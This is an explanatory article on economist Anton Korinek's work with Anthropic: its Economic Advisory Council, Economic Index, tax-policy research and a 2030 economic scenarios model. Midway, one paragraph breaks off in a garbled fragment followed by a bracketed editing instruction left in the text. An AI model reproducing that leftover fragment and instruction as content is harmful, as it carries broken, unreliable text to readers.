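# Anton Korinek and Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council

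## How and why Anthropic formed the council in 2025

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, with posts in the economics department and the Darden School of Business. He earned his PhD at Columbia University in 2007, after several years in the IT and financial sectors, according to the University of Richmond's *More About Anton Korinek*. He first became known among economists for his research on financial crises. He has since turned to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. UVA Darden's *Anton Korinek* page lists growth, labor markets, inequality and market concentration among his subjects.

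Anthropic is an AI company based in San Francisco that develops Claude, an AI model people use through a chat app and other businesses build into their own software. Korinek's formal tie to the company began in April 2025, when Anthropic named him to its Economic Advisory Council, a group of outside economists who advise it on economic research. He was not paid for this role. In March 2026 he took a position within the company. *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (Waters, 2026) reported that he would join the economics team of the Anthropic Institute, the company's new research body, while on leave from the university.

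The council is easy to confuse with two other Anthropic projects from 2025. The Economic Index, a series of reports and datasets on which work tasks people use Claude for, began in February. The council followed on April 28, and the main job Anthropic gave its eight economists was advising on the Index. The Economic Futures Program, which pays for outside research and holds policy meetings, came on June 27.

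### How the Economic Index works

Anthropic starts with samples of real conversations from the Claude app, where most users are consumers, and from the API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude. To protect privacy, the company anonymizes the transcripts and has Claude read them instead of people. Its January report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), explains that researchers ask Claude specific questions about each transcript, such as how complex the task is or whether the user wants help with work, coursework or something personal. They publish the answers in aggregate.

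The researchers then match each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. A request to fix a bug in a program matches a software developer's task, and a request to tighten a paragraph matches an editor's. Because O*NET links tasks to occupations and the government publishes wages by occupation, they can also compare the conversations with pay.

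The last step, which gets most of the press attention, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives Claude a task and contributes little or nothing else. This includes bare instructions ("translate this document") and what Anthropic calls feedback loops, where the user sends the result back with a short correction, such as asking for a more casual email. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user is learning something, working through a task with Claude over several rounds, or asking for comments on their own work. There is little difference between a feedback loop and several rounds of joint work, and a classifier has to distinguish them millions of times. That alone is reason to treat a shift of a few percentage points between reports with some caution.

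Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues analyzed more than four million conversations for the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). They classed 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation. Software development made up 37.2% of use and writing 10.3%. About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks.

These numbers changed in later reports. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that users were increasingly handing over whole tasks, and that it expected the trend to speed up. But in the next sample, from November 2025, 52% of conversations in the app were augmentation and 45% were automation, a move back toward collaboration, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* noted. Automation remained dominant in the API, as one would expect when programs rather than people send the requests. In the same report,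 Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks in the app, and the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations it sampled.

In the June 2026 Index report, the most recent one, Anthropic's researchers wrote that "chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI," because so much use had shifted to products in which Claude works alone for long stretches, such as Claude Code, for programming, and Cowork, for longer tasks of other kinds. The researchers replaced seven-day samples with daily sampling and started to record what people got from their conversations. In chat and Cowork, 17% of conversations ended in an explanation, 15% in a document or report and 11% in guidance. Personal use rose from around 35% of these conversations on weekdays to just under half on weekends.

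In the main text of the June report, the researchers rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than giving an overall split between automation and augmentation. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. Blog posts are the clearest case. Someone who writes one in chat or Cowork typically goes through 13 rounds with Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. So whether people appear to automate or collaborate depends heavily on which product they use, and a company can change the result by launching a new product, even if the work stays the same.

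### What usage data can tell economists about jobs

Records like these are good evidence about tasks. They cover far more people than most surveys could, arrive quickly, and show what people did rather than what they remember doing. An economist can use them to get a decent answer about whether accountants' or electricians' tasks turn up more often in AI use.

Users' jobs are harder to infer. A conversation that matches a marketing manager's task may come from a marketing manager, a student, or a café owner writing her own ads. Anthropic's researchers concede that they cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. The logs also stop when the session ends, so they don't record whether anyone used the output, whether an employer then hired fewer people, or what happened to workers who never opened Claude.

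It is tempting to treat augmentation as good news for workers and automation as bad news, and I̶'m

[That last paragraph broke off with a stray fragment. Delete it; the section continues from here.]

Whether AI augments or automates a task does not by itself determine whether it helps or harms workers. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic's researchers found that users take 1.53 times as many turns in conversations that match the best-paid third of occupations as in those that match the worst-paid third, and they wrote that this pattern "looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing." It does look that way within the conversation, but the effect on employment could go either way. An editor who works with Claude all day and finishes twice as much may leave her employer needing one editor fewer, or cheaper editing may bring in enough new work to keep everyone busy. The outcome depends on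 demand for editing, which chat logs do not record.

Anthropic tried to fill part of the gap with a survey, launched in April 2026, and linked the answers of about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions. Ten percent thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing a job above 60%. Users who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, though the researchers could not rule out that AI enthusiasts delegate more. The sample differed greatly from the general workforce. About 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

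### The founding of the council

Anthropic announced the council on April 28, 2025. Its members would advise the company on AI's effects on labor markets, economic growth and wider "socioeconomic systems," and suggest where it could expand the research behind the Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*. Verdict reported that the company hoped policymakers, other researchers and business leaders would use the results. The limits of the Index suggest that Anthropic also needed economists to work out what its plentiful data on tasks imply for wages and employment, although the company did not put it this way.

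Two of the eight founding members study labor markets directly. John Horton of the MIT Sloan School of Management works on labor economics, market design and information systems. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania is known for research on wages and on employers' power to hold them down. She was principal economist at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 2022 to 2024, according to the Kleinman Center's *Ioana Marinescu* page. Korinek was the member whose research centered on transformative AI.

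The other members had more varied backgrounds. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University chairs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, and co-writes the economics blog Marginal Revolution. John List of the University of Chicago is known for field experiments, which test economic ideas on people in their ordinary surroundings. His Chicago colleague Oeindrila Dube holds a chair in global conflict studies, according to Shapiro's *Anthropic Forms Economic Advisory Council to Guide AI Impact Research*. Silvana Tenreyro of the London School of Economics (LSE) is a macroeconomist who once helped set interest rates at the Bank of England. Tomas Philipson, a health economist, was acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers during Donald Trump's first term. Marinescu had worked in the Biden administration, so the council included people who had served presidents of both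 parties.

Anthropic planned to add members as its research progressed. Six weeks later, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025) reported ten members but named only Korinek, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had recruited two more economists by June or the count was wrong.

In the published accounts, the council's role was advisory. Anthropic wrote, in passages quoted by PYMNTS, that members would "provide important input" and "help guide our research," but nothing in those passages obliged the company to act on their advice. Neither PYMNTS nor Verdict mentioned a veto over what Anthropic publishes, a right to publish a dissent, access to the underlying data, or pay. Hendrick answered the question of pay only for Korinek. Members kept their university posts and could presumably criticize an Index report in public like any other professor.

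Some of the council members' advice became public in October 2025, when Anthropic published nine groups of policy ideas in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* and credited four members by name. Cowen backed faster permits for energy projects. Marinescu favored a form of "AI insurance," modeled on the US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. Horton argued for a value-added tax, and Korinek and his Virginia colleague Lee Lockwood proposed studying taxes on AI services. Anthropic added that the ideas did not necessarily represent its positions.

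### The Economic Futures Program

Between the council's founding and the program's start, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made headlines by warning that AI could wipe out many entry-level office jobs. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reported the program's launch on June 27 in the context of that warning. Anthropic presented the program as an extension of the Index, with three parts: grants for outside researchers, meetings on policy, and more data from the Index, including datasets that track AI use over time.

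The grants were small, ranging from $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits for using Claude. Anthropic also offered researchers help with analyzing Index data, and asked them to share their findings within six months. That is enough time to study existing data or run a short experiment, but not to study how workers fare in the years after they lose a job, which is the question that Amodei's warnings raise most sharply.

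For the policy meetings, Anthropic asked for briefs of two or three pages on measures that a government or organization could adopt within 18 months. It held the first meeting in Washington in September 2025 with Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. There Abigail Ball of American Compass, a conservative think tank, presented a plan to pay employers a suggested $10,000 a year for training workers on the job. The second meeting, at the LSE on November 5, also launched the program's European branch, according to LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities* (2025).

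In the fall of 2025, Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding the program, for research and further meetings. In June 2026, it announced a $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, which it described in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* as an evolution of the program. That July, in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the company said it had found many small grants hard to manage at once. It now plans to put most of the money into projects of $5 million to $30 million and will not directly fund anything below $1 million, twenty times the largest original grant. Individual researchers can lead a project only if a university, research institute or nonprofit applies for them.

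## Korinek's reasons for joining and his work as an unpaid adviser

Almost everything known about why Korinek joined the council comes from one article, which Hendrick wrote for the Darden School in June 2025. The article is a university's announcement about its own professor and includes no difficult questions.

Korinek told Hendrick that he would guide research on AI and labor markets and give feedback on Anthropic's economic impact assessments, so that they "capture the full picture." He joined because he thought society was unprepared for a technology "on the verge of transforming our world," and he wanted decision-makers to understand the "economic implications of what they are creating." He also hoped to help them measure AI's effects in real time. He presumably meant AI companies more than governments, since he described the decision-makers as creating the technology.

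Hendrick also said Korinek took no pay because he wanted to keep his independence as a researcher. It is debatable how much independence this gave him, but he had no fee to lose if he criticized the company. Hendrick did not mention whether Korinek benefited in other ways, such as through early access to data.

Korinek has said little more about the role since then, even in long interviews. Sablik (2025) spoke with him that September for the Richmond Fed's magazine *Econ Focus*, and Greenberg (2026) hosted him on a podcast, *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?*, released the following April. Both listed the council in his biography, but neither asked him about it and he didn't bring it up.

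### His views on AI at the time

The views Korinek set out in Sablik's interview fit the reasons he had given Hendrick three months earlier. Korinek never drew the connection himself, so what follows is partly inference.

Korinek told Sablik that people should take the leading AI labs' predictions seriously, and that we should not discount it if the head of one worries about 20% unemployment within one to five years. His best guess was that the labs are "not too wrong" about their public timelines. Someone who believes this has good reason to work closely with a lab, which sees new capabilities before outsiders do. He also has reason to check the lab's economics, because engineers can be right about what a model will be able to do and still be wrong about what employers will do with it.

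Because nobody knows which of the forecasts will come true, Korinek wants policymakers to prepare plans for several scenarios, including the radical ones, and to activate the right plan once they see how AI has progressed. This only works with good measurement, because a government can't sensibly switch to its plan for mass automation until it knows that AI, and not an ordinary recession, is causing job losses. So his wish to help Anthropic measure AI's effects as they happen fits his advice to governments quite closely.

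He also thought that too few economists were working on the problem. He called the economics of transformative AI "vastly underexplored," because until recently almost nobody in the field took the possibility seriously. He said this was partly because economists have spent 200 years arguing against the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine takes over is permanently lost to people. As a result, they find it hard to consider that technological unemployment might become real for other reasons. If the most aggressive timelines are right, they may have only a couple of years to find answers. With so few economists working on the subject, a seat on a small council could matter more than it would in other fields.

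His views on power are harder to reconcile with the role. Korinek called for governance structures that "can handle unprecedented power concentration," and said AI systems should serve society's goals, "not just individual or corporate objectives." The council only advises, so joining it did not obviously limit Anthropic's power. At best, he could influence what the company measured and published.

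After a chatbot demonstration in September 2022, Korinek asked himself how to spend the time he had left "before machines can do better research than I can." He decided to work on the economics of AI, above all how to share its gains broadly, and to learn to use the best AI tools and teach other economists to do the same. Learning and teaching these tools made him a heavy user of products from Anthropic and its rivals, and he used Claude to prepare for the interview with Sablik.

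### How he disclosed the tie

Korinek's tie to Anthropic mattered most directly when he was judging its products. In August 2025 he published *AI Agents for Economic Research*, a guide to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. He wrote that by some measures Claude Code had become the most powerful agent of recent months, and he used it to produce many of his examples. In a note on the first page, he disclosed that he served unpaid on Anthropic's advisory board and thanked several people for comments, without giving their employers. One of them was Peter McCrory, now Anthropic's chief economist.

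In the guide's table of leading models, which uses a ranking based on users' votes, Google's and OpenAI's best models are slightly ahead of Anthropic's. Korinek also advised economists to stay flexible and not commit to one company's products.

On January 8, 2026, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *The future of tax policy*, in which Korinek and Lockwood (2026) summarized their research on taxing AI. The editors included a fuller notice, which said that Korinek held an unpaid position on the council and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations. Brookings put the same notice on its web page for the underlying working paper, *Public finance in the age of AI*.

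The notice is missing from the paper itself, though, so anyone who gets the PDF from a colleague won't see it. In the acknowledgments to their working paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) thank their reviewers and mention Korinek's fellowship at Brookings, but not his seat on Anthropic's council. They also left it out of the acknowledgments to the version they prepared as a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) book.

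This looks more like inconsistency than concealment. Korinek's Brookings biography listed the council, and on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Chandar and colleagues (2025) introduced him as a member. Still, a reader of a paper on how to tax AI would want to know that one of its authors advises an AI company, and one more line in the acknowledgments would have been enough to disclose it.

### What the October 2025 policy post reveals about his advice

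No council minutes or formal recommendations appear to be public, so the clearest published evidence of Korinek's advice is the October 2025 policy post, whose ideas Anthropic did not necessarily endorse.

Anthropic sorted the ideas by how much AI might harm workers. It listed faster permits among the policies for nearly all scenarios. Cowen had supported them in a single sentence, in a passage on a cause that Anthropic itself had long promoted. Anthropic placed Marinescu's AI insurance under moderate scenarios, in which large parts of the workforce lose jobs or see their wages fall, and noted that a similar scheme by two other researchers could start at about $700 million a year. It put the taxes from Korinek and Lockwood under the same heading, and Horton's value-added tax under the fastest and most damaging scenarios.

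Even "trace of his advice" may overstate Korinek's influence. Korinek and Lockwood's slides for an NBER workshop (2025) show that they had presented the tax research in September, before Anthropic publicized it, and there is no sign that they wrote it for the company. Anthropic attributed most of the ideas to proposals from, or conversations with, council members, symposium participants and independent researchers, so it is unclear how any particular idea reached the company. The sorting by scenario resembles what Korinek had recommended to Sablik a month earlier, but many other people plan that way too.

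### How the tax proposal works

In their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood write that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes bring in 36%, and individual income taxes bring in another 49%, mostly from wages and retirement income. If AI takes over more of the work, this tax base shrinks just as more people need help.

Raising tax rates on wages would not fix this. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper that builds on Korinek and Lockwood's research, reproduces their formula for the most that a labor tax can raise as a share of GDP:

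(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling is 50% of GDP if capital receives a third of income, and below 10% if capital receives 90%.

Korinek and Lockwood's answer depends on who consumes what the economy produces. They first consider an economy in which machines do much of the work but humans are still the main consumers, and there they would shift taxes from wages to consumption. A consumption tax applies to spending whether the money came from a salary, dividends or an inheritance. In their model, a constant 25% sales tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth, because $100 now buys goods that cost $80 before tax. The sales tax also doesn't affect the decision to save,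 since people lose the same fifth of their money whether they spend it this year or in ten years. An annual tax on investment returns does discourage saving, which reduces the investment that makes the economy grow.

For AI, this means taxing services when people buy them for their own use. A family would pay a token tax on its chatbot subscription, but a factory or research lab using the same model would be exempt because it uses AI to produce something else. Without that exemption, the tax would accumulate along the supply chain.

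Suppose an AI developer sells a $100 service to a software firm, which sells it to a retailer, which sells it to a customer. Each sale is taxed at 10%, and nobody adds anything else to the price. The price rises to $110 at the first sale, $121 at the second and $133.10 at the third. The customer pays $33.10 in tax, compared with $10 if the government taxes only the last sale. A single company that did all three jobs would also owe only $10, so a tax on every sale would favor large companies over chains of small ones.

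A value-added tax avoids this by letting businesses claim back the tax on what they buy. Anthropic noted that the US is the only G7 country without a national one. Horton's idea would therefore provide much of what Korinek and Lockwood's needs, although state sales taxes could also provide some of it. The way Anthropic sorted the proposals makes this connection a little harder to see, because it kept the value-added tax for the most extreme scenarios, while Korinek and Lockwood want governments to strengthen consumption taxes now.

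They advise against compute taxes in the short term. Chips and data centers are capital, and taxing them makes it more expensive to build the equipment that raises productivity. In the Brookings article, they compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

Their advice changes if AI systems come to absorb much of the economy's resources. For example, AI systems might run companies and put nearly all the proceeds into more data centers and power plants. Little of that money would go to wages or household purchases, so taxes on labor and consumption would raise little from it. Governments might then have to tax compute, or AI-owned capital more generally, because there would be little else to tax.

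Korinek and Lockwood treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem. In their model, people live on what the government takes from the AI's capital each year, and the rest keeps growing. A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less capital for later. If people value next year's well-being at β times this year's, the best rate in the simplest version is 1 − β, or 4% when β is 0.96. At that rate, $100 of AI capital that grows to $120 in a year would provide $4.80 for people and leave $115.20 to keep growing.

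The 4% should not be taken as a recommendation, because it depends on assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption. Under a different set of assumptions, with AI capital growing at 20% a year, the rate is about 11%. The useful result is that human patience helps determine the rate even when machines produce nearly everything.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asked why AI systems beyond human control would let a government collect such a tax. If humans remain in control, he saw nothing radical about taxing capital, since most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits. He thought displaced workers were the more urgent problem. He doubted that a large basic income, which is how the money reaches people in Korinek and Lockwood's model, would be enough to help them, and suggested subsidizing work instead.

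### Whose interests the tax advice served

Anthropic discussed taxes on its own product and admitted that they "would directly impact Anthropic's revenue and profitability." That counts in the company's favor, because a company that wanted flattering advice could have published only Cowen's views on permits.

But the gesture was also easy to make, since Anthropic wrote that the taxes "deserve serious study," which commits it to nothing. The version that Korinek and Lockwood prefer would also place a fairly light burden on the company. Businesses that use Claude in their own production would be exempt, and Anthropic could pass on to subscribers at least part of the tax on consumer subscriptions. The advice to leave compute untaxed protects what AI developers most need to build.

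None of this shows that Anthropic influenced the advice. Korinek and Lockwood base it on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 result that governments should generally tax what people consume, not what businesses use to produce it. Economists with no connection to an AI company could easily reach the same conclusion. Korinek and Lockwood also support heavy taxes on monopoly profits, including those from market concentration in AI. If a company earns more than it needed to justify an investment, it would have invested even without the excess, so taxing that excess does little harm. AI developers would be unlikely to welcome such taxes. Anthropic's October summary of the two economists' ideas did not include this proposal, but they may have added it to the paper later.

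The case against taxing AI capital early is less settled than the Brookings article suggests. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find in their model that governments should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. That could happen long before AI systems absorb much of the economy's resources. Weinzierl argues that taxes on capital also help people see the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may outweigh the investment the taxes discourage.

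Korinek's own research provides a further counterargument. In the working paper, Korinek and Lockwood describe Korinek's work with the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, which found that taxes on labor-replacing technology can push companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. They write that similar insights hold for compute taxes, but that this stops working once labor has lost most of its value, which makes it an argument for acting early. In the Brookings article, they left this point out and presented compute taxes as simply self-defeating. Short articles have to leave things out, but this cut removed one of the better arguments for taxing AI developers soon from the version policymakers were most likely to read.

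Anthropic's leaders have since gone beyond the near-term advice. In June 2026 Amodei suggested funding a basic income, if one became necessary, by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). Korinek and Lockwood would give taxes on ordinary investment returns only a supporting role while humans remain the main consumers. At a Harvard forum that September, McCrory compared a token tax to a carbon or tobacco tax and saw it as a way to discourage companies from adopting too much AI, according to Zhao's (2026) report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Such a tax would have to cover business use, which Korinek and Lockwood want to exempt.

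## From outside adviser to Anthropic employee in 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, an internal research body meant to "tell the world what we're learning" about the problems powerful AI may bring. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark runs it as Head of Public Benefit. The Institute absorbed three existing teams, including Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic argued that the Institute could report information that only the builders of the most advanced AI have.

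Anthropic named Korinek as one of three founding hires. He would work in Economic Research, leading a study of how transformative AI could "reshape the very nature of economic activity." That subject is broader than the council's main one, how to study people's current use of Claude.

### When he started and what he gave up

Anthropic gave no start date for Korinek. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a July Washington Post article, Tiku (2026) counted him among three professors whom Google and Anthropic had hired "since May." This fits the March announcement if he began work after the spring term, though Tiku may have used one rough date for all three hires. By June, Korinek was listing the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations. He therefore probably started in May or June, and no earlier than March.

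Neither Anthropic nor Korinek seems to have announced that he left the council. An employee can hardly be an outside adviser to his own team, so his seat presumably lapsed when the job began. His online biographies don't settle the question. In August 2026 his UVA Darden page still listed the council and a Brookings fellowship but not the Anthropic job, so it was probably out of date. He has kept a role at Virginia while on leave. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) describes him as faculty co-director of the university's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI).

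Korinek doesn't appear to have explained the move in public, even though he had told Hendrick that he served on the council unpaid to keep his independence. Cole interviewed him for the university in September and mentioned the job in half a sentence. He may have decided that a full-time job would be more useful than a council seat, given how little time he thought economists had, but that is a guess.

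Korinek has been fairly careful to label his roles. The first page of *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), his slides for a Bank of England keynote in June 2026, lists the University of Virginia, EconTAI and the Anthropic Institute together. In a disclaimer that follows, he writes that the views are his own, come from research at the university, and do not necessarily represent Anthropic's. This is better disclosure than the tax working paper had.

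The disclaimer separates his roles by where he did the research. That was simple enough in June, when he was presenting papers written with coauthors outside the company, but it gets harder as he studies the same subject for both employers. Other people also describe him less carefully than he describes himself. In July, Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, introduced him as a University of Virginia professor and an organizer of "We Must Act Now," a statement on AI signed by over 200 economists. That description left out Korinek's job at Anthropic, whose chief economist had signed the statement.

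### How the scenarios model works

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from September 2026, is Korinek's main publication at Anthropic so far. It presents a model that turns assumptions about AI into figures for US growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030. His coauthors are Charles "Chad" Jones, a growth economist on leave from Stanford, and Anthropic's Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Alongside the paper, Anthropic released an online tool, the scenario explorer, where anyone can change the main assumptions.

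The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, that people perform repeatedly. Capability is the share of tasks that AI affects, and adoption is how often people use AI when they do those tasks. In mid-2026, capability starts at 14% and adoption at 10%, so AI has a part in 1.4% of the work. In the middle of the three scenarios, which the economists call substantial, capability reaches 30% and adoption 40% by 2030, so AI has a part in 12% of the work.

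The next input is how much more productive AI makes each of those pieces of work. In the substantial scenario the gain is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57%. The economists multiply these numbers together, along with labor's 60% share of income before AI, to estimate the rise in the economy's overall productivity:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

GDP rises considerably more, to 8.3% above its level without AI. Most of the difference comes from investment. Automation makes capital more useful, so investors build more of it, and the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger.

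Autonomy, the share of AI's work that it does without a person, is not in the formula because the cost saving is the same with or without a person. But it affects who gets paid, because when AI takes over a piece of work completely, the whole wage for that work goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving was tiny. The economists set autonomy at 50%, 75% and 90% in their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. They also assume that AI creates one new human task for every two it automates in the modest scenario, one for every four in the substantial one, and none in the extreme one.

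Wages then depend on how easily the economy can add capital. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's rate of return, workers would receive the entire productivity gain, and the average wage in the substantial scenario would be about 5.5% higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital becomes scarcer and earns more, which leaves the average wage only about 2% higher. If capital were scarcer still, the average wage would be lower than without AI.

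The last main input is how easily displaced workers change occupation. The model separates managers, professionals, and sales and office workers, who make up 62% of employment, from everyone else, including electricians and cooks. AI affects only the first group's tasks. Workers who lose a job in that group can search in both, but in normal times their search in the second is only 17% as effective, a figure the economists derived from government data on how often job seekers switch. They lower it to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

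Several starting values come from Anthropic's data. The 14% for capability comes from records of Claude use, and the figures for autonomy draw on the Economic Index's split between automation and augmentation. An earlier Anthropic estimate, based on Claude conversations, implied that AI makes people nearly five times as productive on a task. The economists chose a more cautious starting value for productivity, about a quarter of that gain in logarithms, in line with field trials and results at leading firms.

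### Results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
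| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The explorer's web page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, also gives a GDP figure of 10%. The economists ran the AI expectations of 10,980 surveyed US adults through the model, and the 10% is the result for the typical respondent, not for the substantial scenario. The working paper gives a median of 8.6% for respondents.

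Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and write that none can be ruled out today. Almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains were growing. Clark told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact...*, that he expects the technology to improve very fast but spread more slowly than people think.

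The scenarios have no probabilities attached, which is easily lost when others repeat the numbers. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* described an internal model "projecting" that US output could approach $44 trillion by 2030. That is GDP in the extreme scenario; in the modest one, it is $34.1 trillion.

The 11.9% unemployment figure also depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year cognitive workers' pay closes half the gap to the level at which employers would keep everyone on. If pay adjusted immediately, unemployment in the extreme scenario would be 3.1%, but cognitive workers' wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly moved, unemployment would reach 15.2%. The economists acknowledge that there is no agreed value for the speed of adjustment. Cognitive workers do badly in every version,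 but whether they lose jobs or pay depends largely on the speed assumed.

### Who would need compensation

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because labor's 45% share of a much larger economy is about the same as its 60% share of the smaller one. Cognitive workers lose 31% of their combined pay, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating cognitive workers for their loss would cost about 9% of GDP a year, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. They write that transfers on this scale in response to technological change are unprecedented.

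Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, called the paper valuable but this part too pessimistic. He argued that an accountant who retires doesn't have to retrain as a nurse, and a young person can choose nursing from the start, though he conceded that this would do little by 2030. He also suggested moving taxes from labor to consumption, which is close to what Korinek and Lockwood had proposed. His precedents are less convincing, because US unemployment benefits reached only about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, little more than a quarter of what the extreme scenario requires, and Britain's payment to slaveowners after abolition, at roughly 5%, was a single settlement.

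A less impressive technology could leave workers worse off. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's capability, adoption and productivity with the extreme scenario's high automation and slow job searches, and assume that capital is hard to expand. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labor income falls by 4.3% of GDP, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the economy's gains. This case deserved more than a footnote. On the explorer's page, Anthropic writes that society is "far wealthier" in the scenarios where knowledge workers suffer, so the challenge is sharing the gains, but in this case there would be much less to share.

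### What the reviewers and critics questioned

Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Emi Nakamura, commented on an early draft, according to Anthropic. The company did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The working paper's acknowledgments also include Tomas Philipson, the only founding council member thanked there other than Korinek, who is an author. Several reviewers noted that AI could raise the return on capital, and several that wages could diverge between occupations that AI affects and those it doesn't. Both points led to changes in the model.

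Other objections remain open. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. One of the reviewers, Ben Moll, has since publicly argued against forecasts of such rapid growth. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. Moll thinks such growth would require several unlikely things at once, including automation that spreads faster than any in history and enough demand to absorb the extra output.

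Demand is probably the most serious omission. Nolan pointed out that the model calculates what the economy can produce but not whether people can afford to buy it. If a fifth of office jobs disappeared, many families would cut their spending, and shops and restaurants would then lay off people whose work AI hadn't affected. Korinek and colleagues concede that their model can't produce this kind of spiral. Including it would tend to raise unemployment and lower growth in the extreme scenario. They also leave out ordinary recessions, financial crises and anything governments might do in response, some of which could soften the damage.

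The extreme scenario is better for manual workers because the economists assume that machines don't learn to do physical work quickly. The 33.6% rise in other workers' wages depends on that assumption, and the economists stop at 2030 largely because they don't trust it for longer.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* mocked the model for having no scenario in which everybody dies. The day before, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks first among the forces they leave out. That omission is defensible, since a labor market model can show little about human extinction. But the name "extreme" is odd for a scenario that some of Anthropic's own researchers would consider one of the better outcomes.

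The September model's most surprising omission, given Korinek's other work, is the effect of research on AI itself. In the model, research only makes people more productive, and in the extreme scenario faster discovery adds just 0.6% to the economy's stock of ideas by 2030. Yet Korinek told Cole that fully automating AI research could bring "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years," the main result of a paper he wrote with three other economists in May. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because the September model can't produce this kind of explosion and its economists call their result a likely lower bound. They account for faster AI progress by assuming larger productivity gains at the outset, but they don't estimate how likely such progress is.

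### What can be traced to Korinek

Korinek is the first author of the scenarios paper, and Anthropic credits him, McCrory and Charles Yang with coordinating the project. But it names five people other than Korinek, including Clark and McCrory, as having helped originate the project, and adds that Clark "provided direction throughout." Korinek had long recommended that governments plan for several scenarios, but the credits don't support the conclusion that he brought the idea to Anthropic.

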